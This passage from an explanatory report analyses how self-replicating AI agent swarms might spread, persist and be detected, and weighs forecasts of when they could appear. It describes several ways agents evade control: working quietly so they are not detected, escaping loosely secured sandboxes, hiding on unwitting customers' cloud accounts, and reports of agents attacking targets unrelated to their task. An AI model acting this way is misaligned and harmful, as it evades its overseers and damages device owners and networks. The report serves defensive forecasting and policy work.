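A patch can still be enough when R is close to 1. Suppose a swarm has three ways in, each working on a different third of its suitable hosts. Patching one reduces R by a third. A swarm with an R of 1.32 would fall to 0.88 and die out, while one with an R of 3 would fall to 2 and keep growing. The larger problem is that the agents could find a new way in. Guan and colleagues' worm could use new public advisories, so each advisory could add suitable hosts until their owners installed the update.

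Success rates could also rise. In Anthropic's setup tests, notes from earlier copies nearly doubled the success rate. If the success rate of a whole attack rose by the same proportion, R in the example would go from 1.32 to about 2.5. But those tests measured only whether an agent could get a model running, and better notes won't help an agent break into a device that has no weakness it can use.

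Bots that reason with an AI model also leave signs that older botnets didn't. Besides the large download, running a model on an infected device keeps its processor busy for hours, and using a model hosted elsewhere requires a steady stream of requests. Both patterns are unusual for a security camera but normal for a developer's workstation, and they will become less unusual on household devices as manufacturers build AI into them.

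Agents could hide some of this by working at night or limiting how much of the processor they use, though they would then make fewer attempts. In the last row of the growth table, however, copies that make half as many attempts but survive three times as long spread slightly faster than the originals and have a much larger margin against removal. If copies vary and pass on their habits, people who remove only the noisy ones will gradually select for quiet ones.

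### Device makers, internet providers and cloud companies

Device makers can do the most about *p*. Britain has banned easy-to-guess default passwords on connected devices, and Anthropic points to the law as a model, according to Engadget. Makers could also ship devices with their debugging ports closed and provide updates for longer. These measures mostly protect new devices, so the pool would shrink only as people replaced old ones. They also depend on makers of off-brand boxes complying, or on shops and online marketplaces refusing to sell boxes that don't comply. Michael Bailey told Engadget that "even misbehaving agents" will struggle against hardened devices.

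Internet providers can shorten *L*. Anthropic suggests that they notify infected customers and then restrict them to a short list of safe websites, which Engadget says worked very well against Mirai. The evidence for this is unusually good. Orçun Çetin and colleagues tested it with a Dutch provider and reported in 2019 that 92% of the restricted customers got rid of their infections within two weeks, compared with 58–74% of customers whom the provider left alone. Sending only an email made no measurable difference.

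If infections disappeared at a steady rate, these figures would mean that an infection lasted about 5.5 days on average with the restriction and 10–16 days without it. For a swarm that would double every three days if nobody removed any copies, the restriction would lower R from 2.4–3.7 to about 1.3. The swarm would still grow, but it would take about two weeks to double. For a swarm that would take five days to double without removals, R would fall to about 0.8 and the swarm would die out.

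Those numbers may overstate how well the method works. Restarting a device usually removes Mirai, but a swarm might store itself in a way that survives a restart. A provider also has to recognise the infection before it can act, and it may hesitate to cut off a paying customer over an infected TV box that still works. Wrongly disconnecting a household would be serious if it depends on its connection for work or medical equipment.

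Cloud companies control fewer machines, but theirs matter most to a swarm that runs a large model. They can look for accounts that run GPUs at full load after never having used them, warn customers whose servers are exposed, and shut down a rented machine within minutes. A public model hub could slow or question repeated downloads of the same weights to home internet addresses.

### Detecting agents

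All of this depends on recognising agents, and research on that has barely begun. Mittelsteadt and colleagues call the understanding of how to detect offensive agents "deeply underdeveloped" and say that almost nothing is known about their typical signatures and behaviour. They expect agents to vary their methods, keep their activity below the level that triggers alarms and blend in with legitimate agents. An attacker may also spread requests over several models and companies, so that no single company sees enough to identify the attack.

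Some research suggests that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chances. For example, if an intrusion has ten steps and defenders have a 5% chance of catching each one, the attacker gets through unnoticed 60% of the time. Raising the chance per step to 10% cuts this to 35%. An agent that takes hundreds of small steps gives defenders more opportunities to catch it, but the steps aren't really independent, since software that can't recognise the first ten may well miss the rest.

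One proposal is to give legitimate agents verifiable digital identities for dealing with critical infrastructure such as power or water companies. A criminal's agent wouldn't have a valid identity unless it had stolen one, so operators could inspect or block unidentified automated traffic. This seems workable for a water company that expects a limited number of visitors, but it would do little for household devices, whose owners don't check who connects to them.

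Decoy machines look more useful against a self-operating swarm than against a conventional worm. A model running on TV boxes could waste days attacking a fake machine, while a conventional worm loses almost no time. If a third of the apparently suitable hosts were convincing decoys, R would fall by about a third. A rising number of attacks on decoys from different addresses could be the first evidence that a swarm was growing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want operators of existing honeypots to start collecting data on agents, and governments and philanthropists to pay for decoys designed to attract them.

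Import AI suggests a more aggressive defence, in which people release AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. In 2003, somebody tried a crude version with Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks. In early 2024, the FBI took a more careful approach, removing malware from hundreds of American home and office routers with a court's permission. But a router became vulnerable to reinfection if its owner restarted it without further precautions, and the court's authority ended at the US border.

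## Forecasts of when self-operating swarms could appear

Published forecasts for self-operating swarms range from mid-2026 to the early 2030s, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Some predict when a model will copy itself in a laboratory test. Others predict when an agent will run a hacking campaign from start to finish, possibly for a human employer. Few give a date for a population of copies that survives on the real internet while people try to remove it.

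### Extending the trend in task length

Ee and colleagues guess that highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) will become technically feasible between 2028 and 2030. They do not predict that anyone will release one by then, or that it would survive without an operator.

Their method uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes half the time. They suppose that a HACCA needs a horizon of one month and count the doublings still to go:

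doublings = log₂(horizon needed ÷ current horizon)

On software tasks, the best agents of February 2026 had a horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes, and METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months. A working month of 167 hours is about 25 times as long, or 4.7 doublings. At that rate, agents would reach it after 33 months, in late 2028. Ee and colleagues count a month as 192 hours and start from December 2025, when OpenAI released the model with that horizon. These differences almost cancel out, so their forecast is also the last quarter of 2028.

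For hacking tasks, the forecast starts from a UK AI Security Institute figure of 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025. Doubling that every eight months gives a date in the second quarter of 2030. The 2028–2030 range therefore reflects the difference between two kinds of task, not a margin of error.

| Starting point | Task length needed | Doublings | At the historical rate | If horizons double every four months |
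|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 6 h 34 min in February 2026 | 167 hours | 4.7 | Late 2028 | About September 2027 |
| Software, 6 h 34 min in February 2026 | 1,000 hours | 7.3 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2028 |
| Hacking, 1 h 20 min in mid-2025 | 167 hours | 7.0 | Early 2030 | Late 2027 |
| Hacking, 1 h 20 min in mid-2025 | 1,000 hours | 9.6 | Late 2031 | Autumn 2028 |

A one-month horizon seems short for a HACCA, which is supposed to match about ten experienced hackers working for several months. Ten people working for three months put in about 5,000 hours. One month is enough only if the system can split the work among many agents and combine the results. Ee and colleagues accept that a month may be too little, and calculate that a six-month horizon would move their forecast range to 2030–2032.

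#### Is the doubling time seven months or four?

The four-month column fits recent progress better. According to Ee and colleagues, the best agents of June 2024 managed tasks of barely 11 minutes. Going from 11 minutes to 6 hours and 34 minutes in 20 months takes a doubling every 3.9 months. The seven-month figure is an average over a longer period that includes slower early years. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's tasks at a stricter 80% success rate.

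Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a later measurement by METR, which tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and found that it could work for "at least" 16 hours. On the seven-month trend, agents would not have reached 16 hours until around November. Restarting the seven-month calculation from this result brings the forecast for month-long software tasks forward to early 2028. But 16 hours is near the upper limit of what METR's current tasks can measure, so the newest part of the curve is the least certain.

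Progress may be speeding up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's own contribution.

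If the seven-month trend ran at twice its pace, AI systems would be able to complete a month-long software task by mid-2027. The ends of METR's range would give January 2027 and March 2028. These dates are only illustrative, because METR measured progress on a general capability index, not on hacking or replication. Applying the speed-up to the four-month rate would also be a mistake, because that rate may already include some of it.

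#### What a 50% success rate leaves out

An agent that often fails can still be useful to an attacker who can retry cheaply. If an attempt costs $20,000 and works one time in ten, each success costs $200,000 on average, well below the $1 million that Ee and colleagues allow for a HACCA-level operation. Cheaper inference could therefore make such agents practical while their success rates are still low.

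Other steps allow only one attempt, because a failure would alert the defenders. At 80% reliability, the 6-hour horizon falls to 55 minutes. A month-long task at that reliability is 7.5 doublings away. AI would reach it in mid-2030 if each doubling takes seven months, or about August 2028 if each takes four.

The weakest skill could delay self-operating swarms even more. Ee and colleagues cite METR's finding that horizons for using a computer through its screen, as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, though they were growing at a similar rate. Closing that gap would take another 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If a swarm also needed month-long competence at this skill, it would not reach it until the end of 2031 or later on the seven-month trend. A swarm can do many tasks through commands instead, but it would often need the screen to sign up for accounts and pass identity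 checks.

Late 2028 may still be a reasonable guess, but the date depends heavily on which skill, success rate and growth rate the forecaster chooses. A swarm that only had to survive on neglected machines would need much less capability than a HACCA, so it could appear earlier than any of these dates.

### Small models by the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman make the nearest-term projection backed by a research team's tests. They expect that by the end of 2026, small models will match GLM-5.2's present ability to replicate if they keep improving at their historical rate, and say that small weight-based replicators "may be possible soon after". The year-end date is therefore for reaching a score on a test. As The Korea Times notes, Anthropic had removed some security steps from that test, and nobody was trying to stop the agents.

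Epoch AI's 2025 figures give another estimate of the date. They imply that small models were roughly three to nine months behind the large open ones. GLM-5.2 was available before Anthropic published its results in October 2026, so small models should match it by about July 2027 at the latest. Anthropic's date is near the early end of what these figures suggest. Epoch's lags come from general benchmarks, though, so the real wait could be longer.

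Gradual improvement could also produce a sudden change in test results. Suppose replication takes 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 98%, in 67%. Anthropic's small models could already do many of the individual steps, so their failure to combine them does not mean that successful replication is years away. The success rate would rise even faster for an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes.

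Anthropic's researchers also made a broader prediction, without a date. Cybernews quotes them telling readers to "expect a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control. They want people to harden devices against replicators and prepare for a world in which replicators are permanent. The year-end projection only indirectly supports this prediction of a lasting population.

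Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treats Anthropic's post as more of a hypothetical than a prediction. In Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026), she says the likelihood is unknown and that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, was more dismissive and said that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". His remark is fair as a response to the TV-box demonstration, but it applies less to the projection, which depends on how fast small models improve rather than how well they ran in October.

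### Amodei's warning about the whole internet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much larger claim in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he wrote that he worried a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was describing what a swarm might be able to do, and he gave no probability that it would happen.

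His argument starts with the Hugging Face attack in July. He describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could have been catastrophic. He adds that AI progress is accelerating and that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) links to reports of similar cases beyond OpenAI, at Google and Meta.

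These forecasts are weakest on the step from attacking other people's systems to running on them. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers and made no copies of themselves. Better hacking skills would let such agents break into more systems, but to persist they would also need their own model and enough machines to run it.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technologies, offers a way to fill this gap. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, he imagines an agent that arranges to run on an outside cloud provider's hardware, either paying its own way or hiding on the account of a customer who hasn't noticed it. The agent could then hack more hardware or look for money. Aguirre says there would be "no one to turn you off", which overstates the agent's independence.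 The company that built the model would no longer have direct control, but the cloud provider could still switch off the machine if it discovered the agent.

Critics also dispute what the July attack revealed about the agents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and communicated because training had rewarded it. He also says the sandboxes they escaped from had extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the case negligence, not a super-capable AI going rogue.

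These objections are good reasons to think that better sandboxes would prevent many incidents. They do less to refute Amodei's concern, since a company could be negligent again with a stronger model. Developers are also likely to keep rewarding cooperation in training, because customers want agents that work well together.

The phrase "entire internet" is harder to defend. The Android botnet Kimwolf reached about two million devices. A botnet a thousand times larger would need ten more doublings, which would take only a month at three days each. The supply of vulnerable machines would limit growth on that scale long before time did. A swarm would have to keep finding new ways into well-maintained computers as people installed patches.

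But a swarm could do enormous damage without controlling everything. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks worldwide. The update reached those computers through a channel their owners trusted, so a swarm would need to compromise a similar supplier to have the same effect. Such an attack would be very serious even if defenders then eliminated the swarm.

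Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and promised to give independent evaluators similar access to employees. The reply quoted in Tom's Guide doesn't mention a botnet or a date, so it supports the policy but isn't a second forecast, although Tom's Guide presents it as agreement with the warning.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. Amodei was calling for a slowdown that would bind its competitors, and his main example was a failure at its largest rival. Rules that follow from such warnings may also be easier for a rich company to meet than for a small one. But he acknowledged incidents at Anthropic, and a slowdown would cost it sales. His access to unreleased models may also give him information that outside critics lack. His timescale depends mostly on his own judgement, whereas the HACCA dates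 and the small-model projection come from trends that other people can measure.

### The scenario of 100,000 rogue AIs

*AI 2027* is a well-known fictional timeline of rapid AI progress, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), written in May of that year, is an alternative version in which AI systems spread outside human control. Ånestrand wrote it to start a debate about rogue AI and supported it with his own forecasts.

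In the scenario, a developer creates the first model able to replicate across cloud computers in early 2026. The first wave begins about six months later, when somebody publishes an open model that is capable enough. Some users deploy it carelessly, while others tell it to replicate and give it cryptocurrency to start with. The population reaches about 100,000 copies by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

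Ånestrand supposes that 70% of the copies try to earn money, 20% engage in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. Most of the money-making copies send some of their income to the people who launched them, but he still counts these copies as rogue because nobody can control them. His total therefore includes both agents that obey their original instructions and agents that work only for themselves.

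By November 2026, no publicly known case resembled this. The agents that security companies had caught were working for operators, and the ones that had left test environments were still running on their developers' computers. A population of 100,000 would also have been difficult to hide. If each copy used a GPU costing $1 an hour, the population would cost $2.4 million a day to run.

The scenario's main error concerned the start of the spread rather than its speed. GLM-5.2 completed a simplified replication test in 2026, at about the time Ånestrand had imagined a capable open model, but no visible wave of rogue copies followed. Either the model was not good enough for the real internet, or nobody with the means to release it successfully had chosen to try. Growing from one copy to 100,000 in five months, as the scenario assumed, takes 16.6 doublings, or one every nine days, which is slower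 than the growth Anthropic expects even on household devices.

### Why attacks may improve piece by piece

Security practitioners tend to expect AI to make familiar attacks faster and cheaper before it produces a population that runs itself. The lengths of the tasks support this view. Ee and colleagues collected typical times for the stages of an intrusion:

- An attacker takes about 48 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another.
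- Gaining control of a company's central account system takes about 11 hours from the break-in.
- Attackers steal data after about three days and set off ransomware after about four.
- A complete campaign can last for months or years.

These are elapsed times, which include waiting, so they don't convert directly into time horizons. They still show why an agent that can work for 16 hours would be valuable to a criminal long before it could run a campaign alone. Anthropic estimated that agents carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002, the Chinese state-linked hacking campaign of 2025, which had about 30 targets. Google later discovered another example, exploit_agent, a criminal's system for writing and launching attacks.

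The remaining 10–20% may take longer to automate than its size suggests. It includes choosing targets and deciding when to stop, and a swarm without an operator would also have to pay its bills and recover from takedowns. These tasks need different skills from breaking into a network. Criminals also have little reason to automate every decision, since making a few themselves lets them keep control of the proceeds.

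The shift to self-operating swarms may be less gradual than this, however. Copying itself is an ordinary technical task for an agent, and one that could already do most of an attack might need only a small improvement to spread without help. Several years of attacks with human operators would therefore be weak evidence that self-operating swarms were still far away.

### From a capable model to a lasting swarm

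**Motive.** Somebody has to release the swarm, or a developer or operator has to lose control of it. A criminal who gives up control of a swarm also gives up most of the income. States have more reason to want a swarm that runs without an operator, but they also have reason to fear a weapon they can't recall. Vandals and curious hobbyists don't need a profit, and when they might release a swarm depends more on when the tools become easy to use than on when a laboratory first succeeds.

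Renting 100 H100s would cost about $1.75 million a year, assuming a price of $2 an hour each. Ee and colleagues think deployment costs could fall by a factor of 10 to 100 by the time HACCAs arrive, if the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. A tenfold drop would reduce the rent to $175,000, which a successful criminal group could afford. If companies restricted their best closed models to vetted users, most attackers would have to wait for an open-weight equivalent, perhaps for only a few months.

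Better models also help defenders. In the earlier growth example, each copy left 1.32 successors. If a better model raises the success rate from 33% to 60% but better detection halves the survival time, that number falls slightly, to 1.2, even though the swarm is much more capable. But defences will improve unevenly, and those of neglected household devices may hardly improve at all.

Companies that sell computing power may not always report AIs that rent their machines. In Ånestrand's fictional scenario, a cloud provider notices that one of its customers is an AI. The provider or one of its employees then copies the model's weights and sells access to them instead of reporting the AI. The incentive is realistic, because providers earn money from customers they don't investigate.

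**Hardware.** Even if a small model passed Anthropic's test in December 2026, cheap devices such as TV boxes would be no more powerful than before. A swarm running on them could therefore appear well after the first capable small model, while a swarm on gaming PCs could appear sooner.

A swarm could also exist for some time before anyone noticed it and took it into account in their forecasts. In a fictional story by Ee and colleagues, set in 2029, a hacking agent escapes from an American intelligence agency's test. The agency appears to have cleaned it up, but months later security researchers begin reporting an unfamiliar attacker that uses the same methods.

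### Signs to watch

Some of these disagreements should become easier to settle during 2027. The UK AI Security Institute already tracks scores on simplified self-replication tasks, and success at the later stages will matter more than the average score. METR will need longer tasks to tell whether time horizons are still growing as fast as they seemed to be in early 2026.

| What to watch | Evidence for an earlier date | Evidence for a later date |
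|---|---|---|
| Small models in replication tests | A model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completes the whole sequence alone | Small models still fail to combine the steps in late 2027 |
| Tests with defenders | Copies spread faster than people remove them | Growth stops once people patch machines and disconnect copies |
| Simplified self-replication scores | Agents pass identity checks and keep access to new machines | Scores rise only on the early stages |
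| Time horizons on longer tasks | Doubling continues about every four months, including at 80% reliability | Doubling slows to seven months or more |
| Agents caught on real networks | Copies pay their own costs or continue after police arrest the operator | Every agent depends on an operator or a borrowed cloud key |
| Household botnets | Infected devices run a shared model and change methods without new orders | Botnets keep using fixed scripts |

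A captured agent that had kept running after its operator was gone would be the strongest evidence in the table, because it would show that several abilities worked together outside a laboratory. A small model's success in Anthropic's test would be weaker evidence but could come much sooner.

The warnings about 2027 will be harder to judge. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) revisited Amodei's claim in November, and its headline was still based on the July attack on Hugging Face. If no botnet has taken over the internet by the end of September 2027, his critics can reasonably argue that he exaggerated. But he warned of what a swarm could do, so the absence of a takeover might also mean that nobody had released one. Tests against active defenders would help distinguish between these explanations.
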